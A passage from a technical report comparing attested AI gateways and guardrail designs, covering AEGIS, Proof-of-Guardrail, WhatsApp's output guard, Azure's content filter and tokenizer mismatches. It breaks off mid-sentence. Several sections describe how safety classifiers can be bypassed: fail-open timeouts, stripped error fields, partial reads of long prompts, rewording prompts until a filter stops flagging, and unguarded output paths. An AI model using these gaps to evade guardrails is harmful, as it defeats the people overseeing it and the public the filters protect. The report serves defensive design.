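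For a more realistic test, Wang and Tian put the gateway in an Amazon Nitro enclave and sent 30 streaming requests to a live model provider. All 30 finished with valid records. The median request took about 3.3 seconds, so a user would hardly notice a few milliseconds in the gateway. But every contract in this test had only one route, so nobody has shown that the fallback rules work with the errors real providers return. The gateway has to classify each error as retriable or terminal, and providers may use the same code for different problems.

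### AEGIS and its 851 lines

Xie and colleagues put much less into the enclave. Their attested gateway, AEGIS, passes requests and answers through byte for byte. The trusted code is 851 lines in five files, and the operator's ordinary software handles accounts, billing and scheduling outside the enclave. By a broader count applied to both programs, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the closest open-source gateway that runs in an enclave has 10,434.

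The measured image contains a table of permitted destinations, with three entries in the prototype. For each request, the operator's software picks an entry by name and supplies an account credential. The enclave looks up the address and refuses any name that isn't in the table. The operator can therefore choose among the three reviewed destinations but cannot add another without changing the measurement. If an attempt fails before any of the answer has arrived, the enclave reports the failure and the operator's software chooses again.

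For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same code outside an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for 2.0. The delay grows with request size and reached 183 milliseconds at four megabytes, roughly the size a request with images might be. These numbers can't be compared directly with Wang and Tian's 0.442 milliseconds, because only the AEGIS test included an enclave.

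Xie and colleagues argue for a small program because the client's trust depends on somebody having read it. They planted ten faults in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Both faults Codex missed concerned routing. In one, a destination's hostname did not match its path, and in the other, the operator could control the model named in the request. So even in a program this short, a reviewer can miss a fault that sends a request to the wrong place. Xie and colleagues regard the test as a pilot, not as proof that a human audit would be complete.

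They also object to gateways that rewrite requests. If the attested program converts the text, the attestation shows that the converter ran, but not that the provider received what the client wrote. Wang and Tian's gateway converts requests, so the client repeats the conversion and compares hashes. That works, but the client needs a correct copy of the conversion code for every provider.

Wang and Tian's program has to interpret contracts, build calls in each provider's format, read token counts and calculate charges. A reviewer therefore has more to read than with AEGIS, but the program also gives the client a record of the route. AEGIS currently issues no receipt, although Xie and colleagues note that an operator could add one, so the client knows only that its request went to one of the three destinations in the table. That is enough for the premise if the client accepts all three, but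 if it accepts only two, AEGIS gives it no evidence that the operator avoided the third.

One of the providers in Xie and colleagues' tests was OpenRouter, which is itself a gateway that selects among providers. Fixing a gateway as the destination determines only where the request goes first.

The choice of account can matter too. If a provider lets account owners read stored requests, the operator of AEGIS could pick an account with storage switched on and read the prompts at the provider, without breaking into the enclave. In Wang and Tian's design, the account is part of the route, so the client can require a particular one. The account owner also sends the account's credential to the enclave encrypted, whereas AEGIS leaves credentials with the operator.

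The two designs also differ in how easily an operator can add a provider. AEGIS requires a new image, which every client must approve, though switching accounts or changing prices does not. In Wang and Tian's design, the operator signs a new policy, and each client's contract determines whether the gateway may use the new provider for that client. AEGIS suits a company that uses a few providers and mainly fears tampering, while the contract-based design suits one that must show an auditor which provider handled a given request.

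### A release that did not match its source

Both designs assume that the gateway is running the reviewed program. An attack on LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, shows how that assumption can fail. On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which most Python projects install packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker seems to have bypassed the project's build system and uploaded the packages directly. LiteLLM suspects that the attacker got a maintainer's credentials through Trivy, a security scanner the project used in its builds.

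The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the machine and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an official-looking address that does not belong to the project. The source code on GitHub was clean, and LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes the incident as dependency confusion, a trick that makes a build fetch a fake package with a familiar name. LiteLLM's own account is more specific and describes a direct upload.

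Several of the checks described earlier could have caught the two releases:

| Check | Effect on the two releases | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the package with its repository | Catches both, since the added code is not in the repository | Malicious code that someone has committed |
| Require provenance from the official build | Rejects both if the attacker uploaded them directly | A malicious build that the attacker starts inside the official system |
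| Fix the version of each dependency | Never installs them | A bad release that someone later selects |
| Accept only gateway measurements approved before 24 March | Rejects any gateway that contains them | A bad measurement that someone approves later |

LiteLLM later carried out the first check by comparing 20 earlier packages and 20 container images with the corresponding versions of the source. All 40 matched. It has also started signing its container images. The signatures will help people who use those images but would not have stopped anyone from installing the two packages from PyPI.

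Attestation would have failed if an operator's automated workflow had done a routine rebuild of its attested gateway at 11:00 that morning, when both malicious versions were available, and installed the latest LiteLLM without pinning the version. The image would have contained the malicious code, and the workflow would have signed the new measurement and entered it in a public log. A client that accepted the latest logged release would have found that the gateway's measurement matched. A second builder who repeated the build at 11:05 would have fetched the same package and got the same result, so a reproducibility check would not have revealed a problem until the package was no longer available. The log would still have been useful later for finding out which gateways had run the bad image.

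Receipts and contracts would not have helped either, because the malicious code would have run inside the same program that enforces the contract and signs the close-out. It could have copied the prompts and still produced a valid record of a permitted route.

If the malicious package had been in the operator's ordinary software instead, both designs would have protected the prompts. AEGIS would still have exposed its provider credentials, because the operator's software stores them. Wang and Tian's gateway would have protected the credentials too, since the only copies are in the enclave's memory and with their owner.

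LiteLLM later disclosed a fault that every check in the table would have missed. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* quotes the project's advisory on CVE-2026-84377, published in August 2026. Any user with a valid login could choose the address to which the gateway sent its call, and the gateway would attach its own provider credentials. The code checked requests for forbidden settings, but its list was incomplete and it didn't look at settings nested inside other fields. The faulty code was in the official source, so the releases matched the repository and an honest build would have had flawless provenance. A gateway that accepts only addresses in a fixed table or a signed contract would have refused the call, because it doesn't need a complete list of forbidden settings.

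### Requests on the wrong servers at Anthropic

A request can also go to the wrong servers after it reaches the right provider. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made answers from its Claude models worse in August and September of that year. One was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a new feature, prompts of up to a million tokens, and short requests got worse answers there.

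At first, the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on its own service by 16 September. The other platforms that sell Claude had the same problem on a much smaller scale, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at Amazon and less than 0.0004% at Google.

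The share of affected users was much larger than the share of affected requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If errors were independent, someone who sent 50 messages, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, would have a 33% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). But Anthropic's routing is "sticky", which means that later messages in a conversation tend to go to the same server as the first. This concentrates the errors on fewer people, who each get many bad answers, so a failure rate per request is a poor guide to what any one customer will experience. The rate can also go out of date quickly, as its twentyfold rise in August shows.

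A contract at the gateway would not have caught the error, because Wang and Tian's proof does not cover what happens inside the provider. The provider, the model's name and the address were all correct, so the close-out would have listed a single successful attempt on a permitted route.

Attested model servers would have helped only in combination with a routing rule. If the measurement covered the server's settings, the two kinds of server would have had different measurements, but both would have been on the accepted list because Anthropic had set up both kinds deliberately. The client or an auditor would have needed a rule such as "a prompt under 200,000 tokens goes to a server of the first kind", and a receipt that identified the server. With these, the client could have detected the first misdirected request on 5 August.

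Anthropic could have applied the same rule internally without any attestation, because nobody was trying to hide anything. Its engineers relied on quality tests, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read, but a check on the route would have needed only the conversation's length and the type of server, not its text.

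Anthropic's later report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces worse results to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The service that runs the model was unaffected. Attestations of the model servers would have been valid and would have supported a true statement about which model answered, but they would not have revealed the cause, which was in software that handled the request before it reached the servers.

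### When a safety check changes the model

Some developers switch models on purpose when a request looks sensitive. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would begin sending some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. A developer might also send prompts about hacking to a model with weaker skills in that area. The switch may well benefit the user or the public, but it makes the statement "this response came from model M" false for those requests.

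Wang and Tian's contract can express such a switch only in part, because its fallback rules respond to failures. If provider A rejects a flagged prompt with an error, the gateway can classify that error as a separate kind of failure, and the client can decide whether that kind permits a move to model N. But if A's model declines in an ordinary answer, the gateway records a success and doesn't switch.

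If the gateway has its own classifier and sends flagged prompts straight to N, the client has to list N as a starting route. The contract would then let the operator send any prompt to N, flagged or not, because none of its conditions depend on the prompt's content. To close this gap, the gateway would need a signed verdict from the classifier and a rule that permits N only when that verdict is present.

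The provider may also make the switch internally, as in ChatGPT. The gateway's call to the requested model then appears to succeed, and the client has to rely on the provider to report which model answered. The provider may have a reason to withhold this, because a receipt that names N reveals to the sender that the classifier flagged the prompt. Someone trying to get past the classifier can then reword the prompt until the receipt names M again.

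## Proving that a guardrail decided on the text that was sent

Customers and auditors may want evidence of what a classifier decided, whether the provider uses it to switch models or to block requests. An operator who advertises that guardrail G protects a service may mean any of five things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | How it can be true while the next claim is false |
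|---|---|---|
| The operator deployed G | An attestation of a running instance | The gateway sent the instance no traffic |
| G ran | A signed, dated record from G | G ran on another user's prompt |
| G ran on this text | A receipt with the text's hash and the client's nonce | G returned "block", and the next service ignored it |
| The pipeline applied G's decision | The reviewed code of whatever acts on the verdict | G blocked the answer, but the client got a copy from a cache |
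| No other path avoided G | Evidence about every connection around the model | – |

A client who cares about only one answer may not need the last claim. Suppose the client's software displays an answer only if it comes with G's signed approval of that exact text and the client's nonce. The software then discards anything that arrives by an unguarded path, so it doesn't matter how many such paths exist. But some guardrails protect other people from the client. A filter against weapon-making instructions protects the public from the person who sent the prompt, who would gladly accept an unapproved answer. The operator therefore has to enforce this filter inside the pipeline, and an auditor will want to know that no answer ever left without approval.

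### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that no request or response can bypass a guardrail's decision. The term comes from operating-system security, where it means that the system checks permission for every access to every file, including repeated accesses.

For the output classifier, complete mediation means that every path from the model server to the client goes through the classifier, and that whatever receives the verdict obeys it. Neither condition concerns the classifier's own code. Suppose the model server sends answers only to the classifier, and an engineer then adds a second connection straight to the gateway so that customers still get answers when the classifier is slow. The classifier's measurement and its error rate on the text it receives stay the same, but some answers now reach clients unchecked. Evidence of complete mediation therefore has to come from the neighbouring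 services. The model server's measured settings can show where it sends answers, and the gateway's can show which services it accepts them from.

Output can bypass the current guardrail by paths that are easy to overlook. A gateway may store answers to common prompts and return them without calling the model again. If the moderation team replaces the classifier on Monday, a stored answer sent on Tuesday has only the old version's approval. A classifier that checks only final answers also misses output that leaves as a search query or a command to another program.

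The classifiers in the six-service example are in line, so the text passes through them. In other systems, a separate program sends the text to the classifier, receives a verdict and acts on it. Because the classifier can't block text itself, enforcement depends on the calling program, and that program's attestation matters at least as much as the classifier's.

### A classifier that runs before the rewriter

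If the operator in the six-service example runs the input classifier before the rewriter, the classifier's receipt contains a1, the hash of the original prompt, instead of b7, the hash of the rewritten text. The receipt is accurate, but it supports only the claim that G approved what the user typed, not the rewritten text sent to the model.

The difference is small if the rewriter only corrects spelling. But if the user types 12 words and the rewriter adds about 15,000 words of search results, the classifier has examined less than 0.1% of what the model reads.

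Checking the text after the rewrite has disadvantages too. The classifier then reads the operator's standing instructions as well, and a line such as "never advise on overdoses" may set off a false alarm. The rewriter may also have removed an abusive remark. Removing it does no harm to the model, but it hides the abuse from an operator who wants to find the accounts responsible. An operator can run the classifier both before and after the rewrite, which takes about twice the computation. Each approval should then include the hash of the text it covers.

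A filter may also run on the finished prompt but examine only part of it. Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, has a built-in content filter. According to an older edition of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, it checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An optional separate check looks for instructions that a third party has planted in text the developer has labelled as documents. Approval from such a filter covers the user's last message for those four categories, not everything the model read.

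### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, designed a system for people who use an AI agent that a stranger operates. The developer claims that the agent has a guardrail, but keeps its instructions secret, so users can't check. Jin and colleagues want to catch developers who forgot or misconfigured the guardrail as well as those who lie about it. Their system works as follows:

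1. The developer packs a public guardrail *g*, its settings and some surrounding code into a wrapper program *f*, whose source is also public. The developer loads *f* into an enclave, and the platform measures it.
2. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent *A*. The measurement doesn't cover *A*, so *A* can stay secret.
3. When a user sends an input *x*, the wrapper runs *A* and applies *g* to the agent's inputs, its outputs and any tool calls (requests to run other programs).
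4. The wrapper obtains a signed attestation document that contains the measurement and Hash(*x*, *r*), where *r* is the response. This hash is called a commitment, because the developer can't later substitute another input or response.
5. The user works out the expected measurement from the public source, checks the signature and the measurement, and hashes *x* and *r* to compare them with the commitment. None of this requires contact with the developer.

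A valid proof supports the claims that the guardrail ran on this text and that its decision took effect, provided that reviewers have confirmed that the wrapper's code releases a response only after *g* has passed it and commits to the response it releases. The proof covers only the response it comes with, so a developer could run an unguarded copy of the agent elsewhere, and users who never ask for a proof would not notice.

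Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an Amazon Nitro enclave, with GPT-5.1 as the model. Inside the enclave, they set up a small local server as the agent's only route to a language model. The server achieves complete mediation by intercepting every input, output and tool call and applying the guardrail. They turned off streaming to simplify the checks.

They then simulated three attacks. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification failed in all 210 trials, as it should have. The tests show that the software makes the intended comparisons. But any correct use of hashes and signatures would pass them, so they provide little evidence about faults in the wrapper itself.

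Such faults matter because the unmeasured agent runs inside the same enclave as the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn that the wrapper must not let the agent bypass the guardrail, and suggest that developers load only material that can't be executed, such as prompts. A developer who has written private tools would then have to publish them as part of the wrapper or leave them out.

The version deployed as a chatbot on Telegram makes a weaker commitment, which leaves out *x*. The agent passes its intended answer to a program in the enclave that obtains the attestation. A user with a valid proof for "Yes, that is safe" can tell that the guardrail passed those words, but not which question they answered.

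The user also has to compare the attested text with the message on the screen. In the paper's sample conversation, a user asks whether to invest $20,000 of savings in a new cryptocurrency token. The visible answer begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", but the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The printed sample may be condensed from the real exchange. Still, a user who found such a difference in practice would have to treat the proof as failed, even if both texts gave the same advice.

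Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25 to 38% slower:

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Agent's responses in the content-safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki, a fact-checking program | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Agent's responses in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

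Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took the user about 5 milliseconds. Few people would notice either delay in a chat.

The difference in price is larger. The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. The enclave requires a larger machine because it has to hold the guardrail's whole runtime in memory, including a Linux kernel. A developer who already rents a larger machine would see a smaller increase.

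Jin and colleagues also measured how well the guardrails worked. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54, for an F1 score of 0.56. It missed 46 of every 100 unsafe items, and 41 of every 100 items it flagged were safe. A proof that the guardrail ran would be just as valid for a missed item as for any other. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail to find its weaknesses. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety, and advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community regards as best practice.

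### A guardrail behind an outside API

In these experiments, Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent the text to it through the gateway OpenRouter and acted on the reply. The measurement therefore covered the wrapper's code but not the classifier.

A valid hardware-backed proof in this arrangement shows that the wrapper's code called OpenRouter, asked for Llama Guard 3 and handled the reply as the public source specifies. It does not show that Llama Guard 3 produced the reply. OpenRouter, or the provider it selected, could have run another version of the classifier, a compressed copy with different error rates, or a program that approves everything. Anyone relying on the proof therefore has to trust both companies about which model produced the verdict.

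Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and let users decide whether to trust the outside services. They suggest that the wrapper could use certificate pinning, accepting only a certificate it already knows for a given address. Pinning would show that the wrapper had reached the real OpenRouter, but not which model ran there.

Reviewers should also check how the wrapper handles a failed call. If its code releases the response when OpenRouter doesn't answer in time, the proof is still valid, because the measured program did what its source specifies.

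The most direct solution is to run the classifier inside the enclave. Llama Guard 3's eight billion parameters take up about 16 GB at two bytes each. That is all the memory of the machine in the experiment, so the developer would need a larger machine or a compressed classifier. A small rule-based guardrail would fit easily. Alternatively, the classifier could run on its own attested server, which the wrapper could verify before sending it any text.

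### WhatsApp's output guard

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs the guardrail on a separate attested server. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), an NCC Group report for Meta, describes the version that summarises unread messages. The orchestrator uses one model to write the summary and another, the Output Guard LLM, to check whether the summary complies with Meta's standards. Each model runs on its own machine with its own GPU. The orchestrator verifies both machines, so a classifier other than the one Meta logged should fail verification.

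The summariser was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which anyone can download. The output guard is a private Meta model that third parties can inspect only under a confidentiality agreement, so the public can't test how often it makes mistakes. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the prompts and judged them fit for purpose. They also suggest depositing the private files with a third party so Meta could later prove exactly what had been running.

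Anyone can measure the accuracy of Llama Guard 3, but the proof in Jin and colleagues' experiment does not establish that this model gave the answer. The attestation for WhatsApp's guard identifies the program that answered, but outsiders cannot measure that program's accuracy.

A verdict can also depend on a threshold outside the model. If a classifier gives an answer a risk score of 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 blocks it and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through, even with the same weights. Meta has a separate log category for the orchestrator's "thresholds for integrity checks", so a change to them should leave a public record. A receipt for a guardrail's decision needs to identify the threshold as well as the model.

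The orchestrator has a separate connection to each model, including the output guard, so its code has to withhold any summary the guard rejects. At the time of the review, the model servers did not verify the program that called them, so the summariser would write a summary for any program that could reach it, whether or not that program consulted the guard.

This doesn't affect a WhatsApp user much, because the phone accepts summaries only from an attested orchestrator. Bakos Lang and colleagues were instead concerned that an attacker might temporarily replace the orchestrator with a rogue program, use it to break into the model servers, and then restore the real orchestrator, which would go on sending private messages to those servers. They concluded that the model servers must be able to reject hostile requests safely. An auditor trying to confirm that nobody ever received an unchecked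 summary would have to consider every program that could reach the summariser.

A guardrail is another program that reads private text. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe the risk of someone replacing the output guard with a version that records conversations. The orchestrator's check limits the replacement to versions that Meta has logged, so it is important to revoke bad versions quickly. The guardrail's verdict may also be sensitive. An observer might infer it from the amount of encrypted traffic between the orchestrator and a classifier alone, and Meta reports that it designed the system to prevent this.

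Bakos Lang and colleagues do not regard any guardrail on a language model as a hard security boundary, because untrusted text can manipulate any language model. They considered the risk here modest mainly because the summariser cannot access sensitive functions, so the worst result is an incorrect summary.

### What Azure's filter does when it cannot finish

Azure OpenAI's content filter provides no attestation, so a customer must rely on Microsoft's documentation and the fields in each response. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that the system runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classifiers. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the system fails open, meaning the request completes without filtering.

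For an ordinary request with a single answer, the documented outcomes are:

| Outcome | HTTP status | Reason given for the end of the answer | Other sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the prompt | 400 | None | An error with the code `content_filter` |
| The answer passes | 200 | `stop` or `length` | None needed |
| The filter blocks the answer | 200 | `content_filter` | The text is usually missing |
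| The filter does not run on the answer | 200 | `length` in Microsoft's example | An error with the code `content_filter_error` |

Status 200 is the web's general code for success, so an application that checks only the status and the reason the answer ended can't distinguish an answer that passed the filter from one that the filter never examined. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object. A customer's application that does so can withhold unfiltered answers, which makes the service fail closed from the user's point of view.

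The error object is an unsigned field, so a gateway between Azure and the application could remove it, possibly by accident while converting the response into another provider's format. The application would then receive what looks like a normal answer. A signed receipt that recorded "no decision" would be safer, because the client could require a receipt and would notice if it were missing.

The filter can also flag content without blocking it. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes an "annotate" mode in which some classifiers do this. In one sample response, the result for code copied from a public repository is `detected: true` and `filtered: false`. In Microsoft's newer documentation, a guardrail is a policy that developers assign to a deployed model, and each control in the policy either blocks or annotates. A customer with permission to edit the policy can therefore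 switch a control from blocking to flagging without changing the classifiers. Evidence that the filter ran on the text would be the same under either setting.

### Verdicts that arrive after the text

When an answer is streamed, the claim must also cover when the filter made its decision. By default, Azure collects the answer in a buffer, runs the filter on the buffered text, and releases that text as a chunk if it passes. The client receives only text that the filter has approved, but the filter approves each chunk rather than the whole answer. If it blocks the fourth chunk, the client still has the first three.

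Microsoft also offers an asynchronous filter, which runs while the text goes straight to the client. If the filter finds a violation, Azure stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the offending text, so a shorter answer may arrive in full before the signal.

In a sample from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter detects protected text and ends the stream. Its final message covers characters 65 to 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt. Such messages apply only to text the client has already received, so 991 characters had gone out before the filter's decision.

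Asynchronous filtering therefore supports a weaker claim. A client can conclude only that the filter had checked the text by the end of the stream and had not flagged it, whereas the default setting lets the client conclude that the filter approved each piece of text before it was sent. The weaker claim may be enough for an auditor who reads the record a month later, but it isn't enough for a reader who has already seen a harmful passage or an agent that has already followed an instruction in it.

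The asynchronous filter's messages include a number, `check_offset`, that shows how far the filter has finished checking. A cautious application can hold back everything beyond that point, but this restores the delay that asynchronous filtering was meant to remove, so the default setting would be simpler.

Microsoft (2023) at first required customers to apply for approval to use the asynchronous filter because its signals arrive late, but an unofficial mirror of Microsoft's *Content streaming* lists it as available to all customers. The page recommends the default setting for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing. If the mirror is accurate, anyone relying on a claim about Azure's filter has to find out which setting the customer chose.

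### One wrapper, signed decisions, or failing closed

An operator can provide stronger evidence in three ways, which can also be combined.

Jin and colleagues' design puts the guardrail, the enforcement and the commitment to the response in a single measured program, so reviewers can trace the whole path in one body of code. But the guardrail and the agent's runtime then share a machine and a release. A crash in one may take down the other, and replacing the guardrail changes the measurement that every user expects. The design suits a single agent better than a large service with separate moderation and model teams.

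**Signed decisions.** The services can stay separate if the model server refuses any request that doesn't carry a guardrail's approval. The input classifier would sign a decision

*D* = (*n*, H(*m*), *v*, *p*, *t*)

where *n* is the client's nonce, *m* the text the classifier examined, *v* its verdict, *p* the version of the policy and its thresholds, and *t* an expiry time. Before running the model, the server would do the following:

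1. Check the signature with a key from the classifier's attestation.
2. Hash the text it received and compare the result with H(*m*).
3. Confirm that *v* is an approval under an accepted policy.
4. Confirm that the decision hasn't expired and that it hasn't seen the nonce before.

This makes complete mediation much easier to establish on the input side. An auditor only has to examine one rule in one measured program, rather than list every service that can reach the model server, because a request that arrives by a forgotten path will not have a valid decision. The rule would also catch a classifier that ran before the rewriter, since the decision would contain a1 while the text had the hash b7.

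The six-service example needs one adjustment. Its model server receives tokens, with hash c4, while the classifier approved text with hash b7. The tokenizer service could check the decision and sign a new one for the tokens, or the model server could do its own tokenizing. The second option is simpler. (Even then, the classifier and the tokenizer might interpret the same characters differently, which is a separate problem.)

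Checking outputs needs another method, because the model server can't require approval for an answer it hasn't written yet. It can instead encrypt the answer with a public key from the output classifier's attestation, so that no other service can read it. The classifier decrypts the answer, checks it and, if it passes, encrypts it for the client. This gives complete mediation as long as the model server sends out no unencrypted copy and the classifier releases only answers it approves.

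Signed decisions create new reasons for refusing requests. A decision may expire while its request waits in a queue. If the moderation team releases a new classifier before the model server's list of accepted measurements includes it, the server will refuse everything the new classifier approves.

**Failing closed.** The other two methods help only if the software refuses a request when the guardrail gives no verdict. Suppose the service handles a million requests and the output classifier finishes 99.9% of its checks in time. Failing open would send out 1,000 unchecked answers, while failing closed would return 1,000 errors. If the classifier would have blocked 5 of those answers, failing closed withholds 995 acceptable answers to stop 5 bad ones. Adding an input classifier that is equally reliable and fails independently raises the number of failed requests to about 2,000 (1 − 0.999² ≈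 0.2%).

How many requests a time limit refuses, and how long users wait, also depend on how long the guardrail takes. In Jin and colleagues' enclave, Llama Guard needed about half a second on average, so a limit of several seconds would probably cause few refusals. Loki took 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12. A 20-second limit would cut off a large share of its checks, and a 60-second limit would leave some users waiting a full minute.

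A second instance of the classifier can reduce the number of refusals. If each instance fails on one request in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. But a faulty update can make both fail together, because they usually run the same software. A backup from another developer avoids this, but the operator then has to test two guardrails with each model, and the claim becomes "G or G′ approved this answer".

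| Remedy | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Cost in availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measured wrapper | The guardrail's code, its decision and the response belong together | Services that the wrapper calls outside the enclave | Guardrail and agent can fail together |
| Signed decisions | No unapproved request can use the model server | The output side, which needs encryption as well | Late, expired or unrecognised decisions become refusals |
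| Failing closed | No text passes the guardrail without a verdict | Paths that avoid the guardrail | Every guardrail outage becomes an outage of the service |

An operator who can't accept the refusals could let unchecked answers through with a signed record that the guardrail reached no decision. Each client could then decide how to handle them. A homework helper for children might discard such answers, while a programmer's tool might show them with a warning. This is a reasonable compromise when the guardrail protects the client. It would be useless for the filter against weapons instructions, because the person who receives the unchecked answer is the one the filter is meant to stop.

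## When services read the same text differently

A classifier's signed decision contains a hash of the text it approved. If the model server's input matches that hash, the server received the same bytes. But the classifier and the model each process tokens converted from those bytes, and the two conversions can differ.

### From bytes to tokens

NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a guide for developers who train models through a web interface, describes how a server handles a request. The request arrives as a structured list of messages. A chat template, a short formatting program supplied with the model, turns the list into one string and marks where each speaker's turn begins. The tokenizer converts the string into token IDs, numbers that refer to entries in the model's vocabulary. The model generates more IDs, which the server converts back to text and parses into a reply.

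The interpreted input is the final sequence of tokens that a model processes. Two services with the same vocabulary agree on a request if their interpreted inputs are identical. Services with different vocabularies agree if their tokens spell the same characters, assign each passage to the same speaker and cover the same stretch of text. Identical request bytes don't guarantee agreement, and they aren't necessary for it, since two requests that differ only in the spacing between their fields usually give the same interpreted input.

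Services can turn the same string into different inputs for several reasons. One is that their vocabularies may differ, even between versions from one developer. The 201,088-entry vocabulary of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models is GPT-4o's vocabulary with chat-format markers added. A tokenizer with GPT-4o's vocabulary splits those markers into ordinary tokens.

The templates may differ even for a single model. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* notes that vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has several templates for one Llama model, while Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, has another. Microsoft warns developers that identical requests can produce substantially different tokens on different serving programs.

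Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent. The two look the same on screen, but in UTF-8 the first takes two bytes and the second takes three. Normalization converts both to the same form. If the classifier normalizes text and the model server doesn't, they may tokenize different characters.

Special tokens, such as the markers between turns, have reserved IDs. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a model that generated such a marker in the wrong place. The server returned the marker as text, and on the next turn encoded it as several ordinary tokens instead of its single reserved token.

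A service may also truncate text that exceeds its length limit. All these differences can weaken a classifier, because it may then classify an input that the model never received.

### A classifier that reads a quarter of the prompt

Suppose the input classifier reads at most 512 tokens and receives a prompt of 2,000. It approves the prompt after reading the first 512, and its receipt contains the hash of the whole prompt because that is what it received. The signature is valid and the hash matches the model server's, but the classifier never read the other 1,488 tokens. If the operator's standing instructions fill the first 600 tokens, the classifier has read none of the user's text.

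The percentage also depends on which service's tokens one counts. If the classifier's vocabulary splits the same prompt into 2,500 tokens, 512 of them cover only about 20.5% of it. A record of what the classifier examined should therefore give positions in characters or bytes, which don't depend on the vocabulary.

The classifier could instead read the prompt in several windows. A 2,000-token prompt needs four windows of 512 tokens, or five if neighbouring windows overlap by 64 tokens to keep a sentence on a boundary whole. Using several windows takes more computation and raises the number of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, it may flag up to 5% of harmless prompts that are split into five. It can also miss a problem that depends on two passages too far apart to fit in the same window.

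### Decoding and encoding again

Most tokenizers build long tokens by merging short ones, and keep the short ones in the vocabulary. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives an example in which a model generates " no" and then "body" as separate tokens, which the server decodes to " nobody". When another program encodes that text, it gets one token ID for the whole word instead of the original two.

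Yan and Murawaki measured how often this happens. They generated 1,000 texts at each of five lengths with three models, one each for English, Japanese and Chinese. Between 3.9% and 8.7% of the texts came back with different IDs at 25 tokens, and between 34% and 66% did at 400 tokens. Typically fewer than 0.5% of the tokens were affected, but a longer text is more likely to contain one.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, found much lower rates in answers to arithmetic and school mathematics problems. The smallest of their four models had the highest rate: 5.2% of its answers to one set of problems changed. In settings without that combination of model and problems, at most 0.39% of answers changed. At most 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. The kind of text probably explains part of the gap, and Dong and Qin also excluded answers that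 ended in the middle of a character. An operator can't assume that either set of rates applies to its own service.

These changes matter for receipts because servers often rebuild the prompt from text on every turn. If a receipt contains a hash of the token IDs in the model's first answer, that hash may not match when the same answer returns as part of the next prompt, even though nobody has changed a letter. With the English model in Yan and Murawaki's test, this would have happened to more than half of 400-token answers. A hash of the text would still match in these cases, but the client couldn't tell from it that the model was reading different tokens.

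The difference can affect what a model does. *Say Anything but This* (2026) reports that models sometimes fail to recognise two sequences of IDs as the same text. But a bigger risk is that the server changes the text itself while rebuilding the prompt. In cases that Dong and Qin constructed, applying a chat template again left the text unchanged in only two of six conversations. Parsing a tool call and writing it out again changed the text in all nine cases. Often only the spacing changes, but vLLM notes that a parser may also silently correct a model's error.

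### The same Kimi model on different hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so anyone can host them. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a developer ran one of them on vLLM and sent it Moonshot's set of about 4,000 test requests. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all in the correct format. On vLLM it made 248, of which 218 were valid. The developer found three causes:

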